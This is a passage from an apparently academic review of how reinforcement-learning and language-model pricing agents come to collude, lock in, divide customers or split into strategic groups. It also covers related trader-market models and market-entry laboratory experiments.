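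The proof assumes exact gradients. An erratum withdraws an earlier claim that the proof also covers the noisy estimates used in practice, though Forkel and colleagues still expect the result to hold for them. The proof doesn't cover rival firms either, although the table above shows the same effect for two of them.

Preventing a split can lower rewards. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or accept a penalty of 8 to show its partner the answer to a question worth 10. With enough entropy to keep the policies symmetric, the agent learns to take the safe reward, because its partner is too unreliable for showing the answer to be worthwhile.

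Switching exploration off after training can also change the outcome. At τ = 4, firms in the Volume and Niche game value Volume at 2.90 and Niche at 2.52. If they always take the action they value more, both choose Volume and earn 1 each. A test without exploration can therefore show behaviour that the firms never faced in training.

High exploration early in training doesn't prevent a split if exploration later falls below the threshold. Small differences between the firms then start to grow.

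### Lock-in when exploration ends

A firm that has stopped exploring no longer learns about actions it doesn't take. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, show how this can leave firms permanently at a price that isn't an equilibrium. Their firms have separate Q-tables and see all the prices charged in the previous period. They use softmax exploration until a deadline, then always choose the price with the highest Q-value.

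Let *c* be a price that earns each firm a profit of π(*c*) when all of them charge it. The firms charge *c* for ever if, at the deadline, two conditions hold for every firm and every other price *p*:

$$Q(c)>Q(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\pi(c)}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ Q(p)$$

These entries are for the state in which everyone has just charged *c*. The first inequality makes the firms choose *c*, and it must also hold in whatever state they are in at the deadline. The second keeps the entry for *c* the highest as it moves towards its long-run value, π(*c*)/(1 − γ).

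Neither condition involves the true profit from undercutting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two firms earn 4 each at the high price, and a firm that undercuts earns 5. With γ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 80. If each firm's entry for the low price is stuck at 60, both stay at the high price. Yet if the rival charges the high price whatever happens, undercutting it in every period is worth 100. Neither firm has learned that undercutting is more profitable. They aren't colluding in the strict sense, because neither would punish a price cut.

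Chica and colleagues prove that firms can reach this position in two ways:

- **Through their initial tables.** If random starting values happen to favour *c* by a wide enough margin, exploration can't overturn the ranking. The proof requires the learning rates over the whole exploration phase to add up to less than 1/4. With a learning rate of 0.1, that allows only two periods of exploration.
- **Through chance during exploration.** If all entries start at zero and every firm happens to charge *c* throughout, the entries for other prices stay at zero. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with τ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and ten periods of exploration, the proof puts the probability of lock-in at no less than about 0.2%.

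These probabilities are lower bounds, not estimates of how often lock-in occurs, as Chica and colleagues stress. The same argument applies to the competitive price if it earns a positive profit, so lock-in doesn't necessarily raise prices. Longer exploration gives firms more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable. If they still avoid undercutting after trying it many times, learned punishment is a more likely reason.

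The theorem covers firms that all charge the same price, but firms in different strategic groups could get stuck in the same way. Once exploration had become rare in the 2024 simulation, a price-taking firm that made a random price cut would usually return to its normal policy immediately. It would therefore usually try only a brief discount, whereas dumping requires several cuts in a row and then a long period at a low price. The firms' policies could therefore stop changing because exploration had faded, even if some firms had not found their best strategy.

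### When designers choose how the firms learn

Simulations usually give every firm the same learning rate, exploration schedule and discount factor. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) ask which settings competing designers would choose. Two Q-learners set whole-number prices from 0 to 6, each seeing the other's last price, and the learner with the lower price serves the whole market. Each designer picks one of 1,000 combinations of settings to maximise its own learner's average profit over 40,000 rounds, after subtracting the profit lost to exploration.

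Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairs of settings 40 times each. They found one equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and random actions 27.8% of the time. At this equilibrium, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings on the frontier of highest profits were all asymmetric, typically combining a fast learner that explores often with a slow, cautious one. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard this coordination as explicit collusion.

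They also conclude that reducing exploration over time is a poor choice for a designer. But every combination in their grid has a fixed exploration rate, so the simulations don't compare fixed and declining rates. The result also depends on counting profits during learning. A firm that could train its algorithm in a simulator before using it would have less reason to limit exploration early on, or to continue it later.

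If competing firms kept exploring this much, lock-in would be much harder to sustain, but niches could survive. In the Volume and Niche game, each firm's role remains its best choice as long as both firms act at random less than 80% of the time.

### How to test whether the firms have settled

For small games with known profits, Chica and colleagues describe an exact test for an equilibrium. It calculates what each firm's policy is worth in every state, then checks whether any different choice in any state would be worth more. In a large simulation, experiments have to take the place of this calculation:

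| Experiment | If the groups are niches | If the groups come from lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain one firm from scratch while the others' policies stay fixed | It earns no more than before | It finds a more profitable strategy |
| Let all the firms explore again, then stop | The groups return, perhaps with different members | The groups change size or disappear |
| Repeat the training with new random seeds | Group sizes stay within a narrow range | Group sizes depend on early luck |

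One firm from each group should be retrained, since a dumping firm may have nothing to gain by changing its strategy even if a price-taking firm would. The other firms would no longer change while the retrained firm learns, but in the economy of Brusatin and colleagues it would still see only two rounded numbers, so the single-learner proof wouldn't strictly apply.

When all the firms explore again, too much exploration would erase even genuine niches, as it does above a temperature of 1.24 in the Volume and Niche game. It is therefore best to start with a little exploration and increase it gradually.

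How much group sizes should vary across seeds depends on how quickly a strategy's profit falls as more firms adopt it. Suppose that price-taking always earns 4 and dumping earns 10 − *k* when *k* firms dump. If four firms dump, a fifth would earn 5 by joining them. If seven dump, each earns 3 and would do better to switch to price-taking. Every run should therefore end with five or six dumping firms, though not always the same ones. Some markets have equilibria with very different group sizes, so variation between runs doesn't prove lock-in, but it is a reason to retrain individual firms to check for it.

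Replacing a firm with one from the same group in another run tests whether the firms depend on their particular rivals. Forkel and colleagues swapped agents this way in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With little entropy, pairs of agents trained together scored 24.5 on average, but pairs from different runs scored only 15.5. With more entropy, both kinds of pair scored about 24.5. Carissimo and colleagues cite similar evidence from pricing, where algorithms that learned to collude priced competitively against opponents they had not trained with. Firms in genuine niches should pass this test easily, because a dumping firm only needs most of its rivals not to dump, whoever they are.

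## Pricing simulations: collusion, market division and copies of one policy

Separately trained firms can earn high profits without splitting into strategic groups. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with two firms that each learned to set prices from their own profits. Most later work on pricing algorithms starts from their experiment, including its test for punishment, which forces one firm to cut its price.

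### Two separate learners and a forced price cut

The firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm *i* sells

$$d_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Sales fall smoothly as a firm's price rises, so it keeps some customers even when its rival is cheaper. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, each firm charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. Joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, which earns each of them 0.337. The *profit gain* places a firm's profit π between these two benchmarks:

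$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-0.223}{0.337-0.223}$$

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

Each firm has its own Q-table and chooses among 15 prices after seeing what both firms charged in the previous period. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average profit gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. In the combination they studied most closely, the average gain was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per period.

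They then forced one firm to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in over 95% of cases.

Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.6 earns 0.355 in that period, a gain of 0.032. In sessions that settled at 1.78, the rival typically responded by charging about 1.54. If both firms charge that price in the next period, each earns 0.250, a loss of 0.073 that already outweighs the gain.

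Because the market is small, Calvano and colleagues could also calculate each firm's best reply to its rival's final policy. In about half of the sessions both firms' policies were best replies, and on average a firm earned only 0.2% less than it could have. Profit gains were small when the firms had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, as expected if punishment keeps prices high.

This market doesn't reward firms for taking different roles. Two firms that both charge 1.7 earn 0.304 each. If one charges 1.6 and the other 1.8, they earn 0.363 and 0.218, an average of 0.291. Yet the firms settled on two different constant prices in 37% of sessions and on the same constant price in 28%. The rest ended in repeating price cycles. The average profit gain was 0.86 with different prices and 0.87 with the same price, so the difference in prices looks like an accident of learning. Identical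 learners can evidently end up charging different prices even in a market without niches, which is a reason for caution about the groups in the 2024 simulation.

The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. This was partly because each table entry was updated less often. Each firm's table grew from 3,375 entries with two firms to over 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stayed the same. With more exploration, the profit gain for three firms reached almost 0.75. Every firm had its own table, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharing one would have lowered their profits.

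### What later work changed

*A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reviews two challenges to this account. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied Q-learners that updated only the entry for the price they had just charged, and found that they kept prices high even where collusion was impossible. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it.

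A rival's price rise sends a firm customers, so the firm has no reason to deter it. The price war may therefore be a learned way of returning to familiar prices after any disturbance. This weakens the claim that the firms learned a strategy for collusion, but a firm that cuts its price still loses money, whatever the reason for its rival's response.

The learning algorithm matters too. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two firms the same algorithm with identical settings, but let each learn its own policy. They compared Q-tables with two methods that use neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a network and learns from randomly drawn past experiences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. The approximate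 profit gains, averaged over 20 runs, were:

| Algorithm | Similar products, as above | Identical products | Identical products, limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-table | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Firms with Q-tables often charged close to the monopoly price, while those with neural networks stayed much closer to the competitive price, especially in the first market. Deng and colleagues suggest that a Q-table firm learns from each event immediately, which lets two firms stabilise at a high price, while DQN's random sampling breaks up the sequence of events. They didn't test this explanation separately. Training length could also account for some of the difference, because the Q-table firms trained for a million periods and the neural-network firms for 100,000.

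Every firm in the table had a separate policy, but the profit gain ranged from 0 to 0.6, so separate policies alone are not enough for high profits. The advantage that Brusatin and colleagues found for separate policies might be smaller, or absent, with neural networks instead of Q-tables.

Deng and colleagues also applied the retraining test for an equilibrium by freezing a trained Q-table and letting a new neural-network firm learn against it. The Q-table firm kept charging about 1.8, while the newcomer settled at about 1.6. The newcomer's profit gain was mostly above 1, and the Q-table firm's was around 0. These Q-table firms were therefore far from equilibrium and could not respond effectively to persistent undercutting, unlike most of those that Calvano and colleagues trained in the same market with the same kind of algorithm. One possible reason is that Calvano and colleagues continued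 each session until neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, whereas Deng and colleagues stopped at a preset point.

### Q-learners that divide the customers

Firms that can tell customers apart have another way to avoid competing. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, simulated two firms selling an identical product that costs nothing to make. One buyer arrives each period with a label, such as a location or device type, that puts the buyer in one of several segments. Both firms see the label and set a price, and the firm with the lower price makes the sale. Each firm's Q-table has a row for every segment but no record of past prices, so neither firm can punish the other for past price cuts.

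Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each design and called a segment exclusive if one firm ended up with the lower price there. In the first two columns of figures below, all buyers would pay the same amount. In the last column, buyers differ in what they would pay, and the segments sort them by that amount:

| Segments | Exclusive | Exclusive, with a price of at least a quarter of what buyers would pay | Profit per firm, buyers who differ |
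|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 93% | 88% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 89% | 55% | 2.57 |
| 8 | 87% | 40% | 2.08 |
| 16 | 86% | 27% | 1.68 |

The firms almost always divided the segments between them, but profit was high only when there were few segments. Profit was 13% higher with two segments than with one, partly because the firms could charge high-paying and low-paying buyers different prices. With sixteen segments, profit was 34% lower than with one. Most segments served by a single firm then had low prices, so that firm had won them by undercutting its rival, not because the rival had left them to it at a profitable price.

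The division can persist without punishment because Q-values include future profits. Suppose a firm earns 10 in segment A and concedes segment B, and each segment is equally likely to come up next. With γ = 0.95, its discounted future profits average 100, so its Q-value for conceding B is 95, although it earns nothing there. Undercutting the rival in B for a profit of 9 would be worth 104. But if the firm last tried that price during a price war, the price's Q-value might still be 90, and the firm will keep conceding. Xu and colleagues call this form of lock-in collusion, but it doesn't meet the strict definition. When they let the firms remember the previous period's prices, which makes punishment possible, profits were much lower.

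Spillovers between segments can also keep prices low. Income from a few expensive segments raises the entries for competitive prices in the others, so the firm has no reason to abandon those prices. Xu and colleagues measured this with buyers who differ, using an index of joint profit that works like the profit gain. The index was 0.74 with one segment and 0.26 with sixteen. It was 0.61 when each of the sixteen segments had its own independent pair of learners, which rules out spillovers.

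Dividing customers is the closest pricing result to the strategic groups of the 2024 simulation. Firms that do this can follow mirror-image policies, where one charges a high price in segment A and a low one in segment B, and the other does the reverse. Both have the same mix of prices and similar profits. By contrast, a firm in a strategic group charges all its customers either a low price or a high one, and profits may differ greatly between groups.

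Two firms that shared a Q-table without an identity label would charge each buyer the same price, so they could never divide the segments between them. Separate policies make that division possible here, and it raises profits with two segments but not with sixteen.

Xu and colleagues also ran a variant that comes nearer to strategic groups, in which one firm could set sixteen prices while the other had to charge everyone the same. The single-price firm tended to serve the buyers who would pay most, and its rival sold cheaply to the rest. The single-price firm earned a profit of 2.24 and its rival earned 2.10. These roles resembled niches but were far from an equilibrium, even though both firms' prices had stopped changing. If the single-price firm had kept its price, its rival could have tripled its own profit to 6.34 by changing its prices.

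### Two firms running one language model

In all the pricing experiments so far, each firm had its own policy. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) instead uses the same small language model for two firms, in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The model reads a description of the market and the prices and profits from the last eight periods, then replies with a price. Reinforcement learning makes profitable replies more likely.

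In *self-play*, both firms use the same model throughout training, so they share a policy. The model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, barely more than the Nash markup of 0.47, and used exactly that markup in all but 2 of 8,000 decisions. The firms earned 1.05 times the Nash profit. They scored 0.06 on a price index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copied the running market, including all the random draws to come, and forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Comparing the copy with the original shows exactly how the rival responds. Even without any intent to punish, a firm maximising only its current profit would follow about 40% of such a cut. The firms trained in self-play didn't respond at all.

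The model hadn't learned to compete in general either. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, as if the currency had changed, it still added 0.50 to cost, although the Nash markup was now 4.73. Profits fell to 11% of the Nash level. The model had memorised a markup that happened to be near the competitive level in the training market.

Tran and Yu also trained the model as one firm against a rival with a fixed rule, then installed it in both firms. This makes it a copied policy, and the results were very different:

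- **A rival that copied the model's last price.** Undercutting this rival gains only one period of extra sales, so the model learned to keep its price high. Paired with itself, it charged exactly twice its cost, for a price index of 1.17 and 1.5 times the Nash profit. Neither firm responded to a 10% cut, which would have been profitable. This happened in all three training runs.
- **A rival that often cheated.** This rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. The model learned to match the cuts. In the first run, the paired copies again charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but each now followed a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money.

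Matching a cheater's price cuts led to enforced high prices in only four of nine runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below. Enforcement, where it appeared, was weak because the firms charged more than the monopoly price, so cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them.

The shared policy therefore earned roughly the competitive profit, while copies of a policy trained elsewhere could earn 50% more. The first kind of copy kept its price high because of a threat that no longer existed. In a macroeconomic model, copying might cause the opposite problem, excess supply. Both problems have the same source, which is that the policy never trained against copies of itself.

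### Matched and mixed sellers

Firms can also use a language model with no further training, giving it only written instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
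| Two told to care only about the present | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Sharing weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) was neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. Matched sellers seem to collude and mixed ones mostly don't, but most of the mixed sellers differ in their instructions or data, not their weights. The patient and impatient sellers run the same model, and two impatient sellers charge competitive prices even though they are identical. The larger and smaller models have different weights, and their prices rose almost as much as those of a matched pair, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following.

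Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by how high and how stable prices were, and argue that high prices are what harms consumers. This measure doesn't show whether the sellers would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu forced price cuts on several untrained language models, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished them, but pairs of GPT-5.2 sellers reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. In one of the other sessions, the two sellers ended up charging different prices. Sellers with identical weights can behave differently because each also works from its own record of past events.

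### One policy, one algorithm or one supplier

People who worry that competitors use "the same AI" could mean that the firms run the same weights, that they trained the same algorithm separately, or that they buy from the same supplier. Four of the experiments above used the same market, so their profit gains are on the same scale:

| Source | How the firms got their policies | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
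| Calvano and colleagues | Same algorithm (Q-table), trained separately | 0.85 |
| Deng and colleagues | Same algorithm (PPO), trained separately | about 0 |
| Tran and Yu | Same weights, shared during training | 0.10 |
| Tran and Yu | Same weights, copied after training against a fixed rule | 0.96 |

Profits range from competitive to near-monopoly whether firms trained separately or used the same weights. The algorithm and the rivals a policy was trained against seem to matter at least as much as whether firms share weights.

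The table can't show whether shared or separate policies are more profitable, because the algorithms also differ between studies. Tran and Yu trained their language models in self-play or against fixed rules. Training two separate models against each other as well would allow a direct comparison. Low profits in self-play also don't imply that firms sharing a Q-table must earn low profits, since Bertrand and colleagues proved that two players with a common table can learn to cooperate.

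The fact that firms share a supplier is weak evidence of how they learn. Deng and colleagues compare their matched firms to online sellers that use the same outside pricing tool, but in their simulation each firm updates its own policy. A real supplier might keep a separate policy for each client, install the same finished policy for all of them, or keep updating a single policy with all their results. It could also raise prices without sharing any policy, by giving every client the same data about competitors. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices rose by 22% when both sellers had full data and by 7% when one had less.

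### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

If competing firms train their pricing algorithms privately before using them, each policy will meet rivals it has never seen. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested what happens then, using Q-learners in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market. They trained many pairs of firms, whose profits reached 70–87% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Then they froze the policies and had firms from different pairs compete.

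When firms trained in different pairs played each other, profits fell to the competitive level on average and didn't recover, however long the firms played. Pairs that had settled on the same high price in training punished price cuts in quite different ways, so a firm from one pair couldn't interpret the responses of a firm from another. If the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the profit index fell by 72% on average.

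When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the firms keep learning without exploring, high profits returned, but only after a very long time. A firm in a real market might not be able to wait that long.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that when each firm saw only its own last price, firms in markets with higher production costs still learned to price well above the competitive level, and replacing the rival made almost no difference. They call this robust collusion, but the high prices don't depend on punishment, because a firm that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a cut in it. Deng and colleagues found that Q-learners with the same restriction priced near the competitive level in a market with low production costs.

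Tran and Yu's language models are a partial exception to the finding that punishment doesn't persist when the rival changes. A model trained against a cheating rival had never faced a copy of itself, but when copies were paired, they kept prices high and punished price cuts in four of nine runs. Matching a rival's last price is simple enough to work against many opponents, whereas the Q-learners' punishments were specific to one partner.

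The high profits that separately trained firms earn from punishment therefore depend heavily on which rival they trained with. Firms with a shared policy avoid this problem because they compete against the rival they trained with.

### Petrol stations and rents

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. According to Deng and colleagues, it found that pricing algorithms had raised average profit margins by 9% since 2017. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software, which suggests that the algorithms affected one another. Margins alone don't show whether neighbouring stations shared one policy, trained the same program separately, or used different programs that reacted to each other's prices, and firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

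Rental software raises the same problem even though the supplier is known. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice brought a case that, according to Keppo and colleagues, targeted information sharing as a means of coordination. Landlords with a common supplier could be following one learned policy, separately tuned ones, or a fixed formula applied to pooled data, and any of these might raise rents. An investigator with access to the software could hold the market data fixed and check whether one landlord's results change the recommendations to another. If they do, the landlords share a policy that is still learning. If they don't, the landlords might still be using copies of a policy that has finished learning.

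## Trader models and laboratory experiments: when a population of learners splits

The economy of Brusatin and colleagues is too complicated for anyone to calculate when its firms should split into groups, but two simpler settings make such calculations possible. In one, traders learn which of several markets to use. In the other, people repeatedly decide whether to enter a market that has room for only a few of them. In both, learners who start out identical can form groups that behave differently for a long time.

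### Traders who learn where to trade

Alorić, Sollich and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, simulated 200 traders and two double auctions, which are markets where buyers and sellers both submit prices. In each period, every trader chooses one of four actions: buying or selling one unit at market 1 or market 2. The price it offers is random. Buyers' bids average 10.5 and sellers' asks average 9.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each market then sets one price for everyone:

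$$\pi=\frac{\langle a\rangle+\langle b\rangle}{2}+\theta\,(\langle b\rangle-\langle a\rangle)$$

Here ⟨*b*⟩ and ⟨*a*⟩ are the average bid and ask. The bias θ is −0.2 at market 1 and 0.2 at market 2, so the prices are about 9.8 and 10.2. Market 1 is better for buyers, and market 2 is better for sellers. Each market rejects bids below its price and asks above it, then pairs the remaining buyers and sellers at random. A trader's score *S* is the difference between its own offer and the price, or zero if it doesn't trade.

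Each trader has its own *attraction* to each action, *A*, which it updates after every period:

$$A\leftarrow\begin{cases}(1-r)A+rS & \text{for the action it took}\\(1-r)A & \text{for the other three}\end{cases}$$

The rate *r* sets how quickly old scores fade, so a trader remembers roughly the last 1/*r* periods. The trader chooses its next action by softmax, with probability proportional to e^(β*A*). The *intensity of choice* β is the inverse of the temperature τ, so a high β means little exploration.

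Attractions to unused actions shrink towards zero. With *r* = 0.1, an attraction of 0.6 falls to 0.07 after 20 periods without use. A trader that neglects an action therefore comes to value it at almost nothing, whatever it would earn, and becomes even less likely to try it.

### When the traders split and how long they stay loyal

With β = 3.45, the traders had only weak preferences and formed a single cluster. With β = 7.14, they split into four groups, one for each action. For very long memories, Alorić and colleagues put the threshold for splitting at about 5.9. In a simpler version, where each trader buys with a fixed probability of 80% or 20% and learns only where to trade, the threshold is 3.55. Since β multiplies the scores, doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so traders are more likely to split when more money is at stake.

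The threshold was generally lowest when the markets were similar, so differences between the markets don't explain the split. Traders also split in a more realistic simulation with 2,000 traders, limited budgets and continuous trading.

In a shorter companion paper, *Spontaneous Segregation of Agents Across Double Auction Markets*, Alorić, Sollich and McBurney (2015) measured how long traders kept the same preferred action. This time rose steeply once β passed the threshold, especially for traders with long memories. At high β, runs of 10,000 periods were too short to measure it for those traders. The theory in the longer paper suggests that it grows exponentially with memory length. But traders eventually change groups, so early luck doesn't fix their roles permanently.

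The split may not be permanent either. In the simpler version of the model, a split is the only possible long-run outcome if traders remember fewer than about 19 periods and β is high enough. With longer memories, nearly everyone may instead end up at one market. Alorić and Sollich (2019), in *Market fragmentation and market consolidation*, found that this consolidation is the long-run outcome when memory is long but finite. Even then, the split can last so long that an observer would mostly see a split population.

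Nicole, Alorić and Sollich (2020) extended the model to three markets in *Fragmentation in trader preferences among multiple markets*. Traders divided equally among all three only if the markets were identical or learning was so weak that traders chose at random. Otherwise, one market usually dominated.

These results are a reason to be cautious about a split seen at the end of a single training run. The firms in the 2024 study stopped learning after 100 episodes, so their groups might also have been long-lived but temporary.

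### Why traders accept the worse-paid side

Some traders in a split population persistently buy at the market that is better for sellers, or sell at the one that is better for buyers. These traders earn less per trade but find a partner more often, so Alorić and colleagues call them "volume-oriented" and call the rest "return-oriented".

Under the standard settings, for example, a buyer who trades at market 1 earns 1.11 on average and a seller who trades there earns 0.92. But 76% of bids are acceptable at that market's price, compared with 62% of asks. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, every acceptable ask is matched, while nearly one in five acceptable bids is not. If failed orders count as zero, a buyer averages 0.69 and a seller 0.57.

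If everyone could see these averages, more traders would buy at market 1 until buyers earned no more than sellers. That happens at about 121 buyers for every 100 sellers, when both earn 0.57. The extra buyers lower the average for buyers but don't change it for sellers, because sellers already found a partner whenever their ask was acceptable.

A split population avoids some of this crowding. In the version with fixed buying probabilities, Alorić and colleagues found that traders in a split population earned more on average than traders at the equilibrium where all four actions pay the same. They also earned more than traders in an unsplit population with the same β, though the differences were fairly small. The return-oriented traders earned more than the volume-oriented ones at any given time, but traders changed groups often enough that they all earned the same in the very long run.

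This split is not a Nash equilibrium, because a volume-oriented trader could earn more by switching. It doesn't switch because its estimate for the better action has decayed. So learners can form stable groups and earn more than in equilibrium even though some of them are not choosing their most profitable action.

### Equilibrium fixes the average, not who does what

Nicole and Sollich (2018), in *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, asked whether a split could also be an equilibrium among fully informed traders. They used the version with fixed buying probabilities and assumed infinitely many traders. A trader's average payoff then depends only on its own choices and the ratio of buyers to sellers at each market.

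Take the traders who usually sell. In one equilibrium, 42% of their orders go to the market that is better for buyers, and both markets pay them equally. Since no trader can do better by changing how often it visits each market, any pattern that produces the 42% average is an equilibrium:

| Population | Example with an average of 42% |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Every trader chooses that market 42% of the time |
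| Fully split | 42% of traders always choose it and 58% never do |
| Partly mixed | 16% always choose it and the other 84% choose it 31% of the time |

These populations look the same in the total figures for each market. Which one emerges depends on how traders learn, and in particular on how they treat the option they didn't take. Nicole and Sollich multiply that option's attraction by 1 − α*r* each period, where α is the speed of forgetting, not the learning rate. With α = 1, a trader forgets unused options as fast as in the original model, and with α = 0 it doesn't forget them at all.

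They set β to about 9 and studied traders with very long memories. The population stayed homogeneous when α was small and split fully when α was above about 0.07. In a narrow range just below that value, theory predicted a partly mixed population, in which one group always uses the same market and another keeps switching. As β rises, the α thresholds between these outcomes fall towards zero. Traders that explore very little can therefore become stuck in a role even if they forget very slowly, but if they never forget, the population stays homogeneous.

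The length of traders' memory also affects whether they split. With α = 0.01 and a memory of about 200 rounds, simulated traders split after around 2,000 rounds but soon became homogeneous again. With a memory of about 1,000 rounds, this temporary split didn't appear, because longer memories average out the luck that would otherwise cause it.

The partly mixed population was also temporary in simulations of up to 20,000 traders. The traders formed three groups instead of the predicted two, stayed near the equilibrium for a while, and then moved to a state in which each trader kept to one market. This took longer with more traders. The partly mixed state is therefore best regarded as a result for infinite populations.

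Firms with Q-tables don't forget in this way, because an entry stays the same until the firm tries that action again. But the thinly trained tables of the 2024 simulation could have a similar effect, because the value of an action a firm has barely tried stays close to its starting value of zero. Starting the tables at high values would test this, since firms would try each action until its estimate fell. If the strategic groups disappeared, undervalued actions would be a likely cause of the groups in the original simulation.

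### Why people should sort themselves in a market-entry game

Small groups can split even if nobody forgets anything. In a *market-entry game*, each player decides whether to enter a market or stay out, and entering pays less as more players enter. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied this with six players. Staying out pays $8, and when *m* players enter, each entrant earns

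$$8+2\,(2.1-m)$$

A lone entrant earns $10.20, two earn $8.20 each, and three earn $6.20 each. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four always stay out. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each player enters with probability 0.22 and earns $8 on average.

The symmetric equilibrium is unstable. Each player faces an average of 1.1 other entrants, which makes entering worth exactly $8 on average. Suppose one player starts to enter 30% of the time. The others now each face an average of 1.18 other entrants and would average only $7.84 by entering, so they learn to enter less. The frequent entrant then faces fewer rivals, earns more from entering, and learns to enter even more often.

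Duffy and Hopkins prove that players who learn only from their own payoffs end up in a pure equilibrium with probability one if the market's capacity (2.1 in this game) isn't a whole number. They call this *sorting*. Players who also work out what the other choice would have paid end up close to a pure equilibrium if they explore little enough.

This differs from the auction model, where traders who never forgot stayed homogeneous, probably because of the number of players. A single player can noticeably change what entering is worth to the others in a group of six, but not in a group of many thousands. Twenty learning firms among 100 lie in between, so forgetting or poor estimates may not be needed to explain their groups.

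The total number of entrants should settle long before individual players settle into roles. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) derives this from an equation that approximates how a population of reinforcement learners changes. The average push on a player to enter more or less often is proportional to the gap between actual entry and the level the market can support. Once this gap has closed, only the luck of individual rounds makes players' behavior diverge.

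### What people did over 100 rounds

Experiments before Duffy and Hopkins's had found that total entry was close to equilibrium but individual behaviour was not. Many were short or kept changing the market's capacity. Duffy and Hopkins instead had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. They ran nine sessions with 54 students in total, with three sessions at each of three levels of information. Students received their earnings from four randomly chosen rounds, plus $5 for taking part.

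An inequality index shows how far each group had sorted. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if two people do all the entering:

| What participants learned | Index in the last ten rounds, average of three sessions |
|---|---|
| Only their own payoff, without knowing that they were in a game | 0.62 |
| The payoff rule and how many people entered | 0.50 |
| The same, plus who entered | 0.65 |

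Only groups that saw who entered reached a lasting pure equilibrium, and two of the three did. One held it from round 54 until the end, and the other for the last 15 rounds. The third held a pure equilibrium only from round 63 to round 69. Groups that saw only their own payoffs came close by the end of the session. Groups that knew how many people had entered, but not who, still had several people switching between entering and staying out.

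These results support the prediction that people sort eventually, but not what the learning models imply about information. Neither model uses the entrants' identities, yet showing them to people made the biggest difference. People who see who entered may recognise a persistent entrant and give way, but Duffy and Hopkins found only one clear example of someone trying to build a reputation for persistence. In that case, three people competed for two places, their average payoff fell to $6.20 over ten rounds, and one eventually gave up. The differences between treatments are also uncertain because each treatment had only three sessions.

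Learning was expensive compared with its rewards. In all nine sessions, participants averaged less than the $8 per round they could have earned by always staying out. Even perfect sorting would have raised the average only to $8.07. A group could have averaged $8.37 by taking turns as the only entrant, but no group did this.

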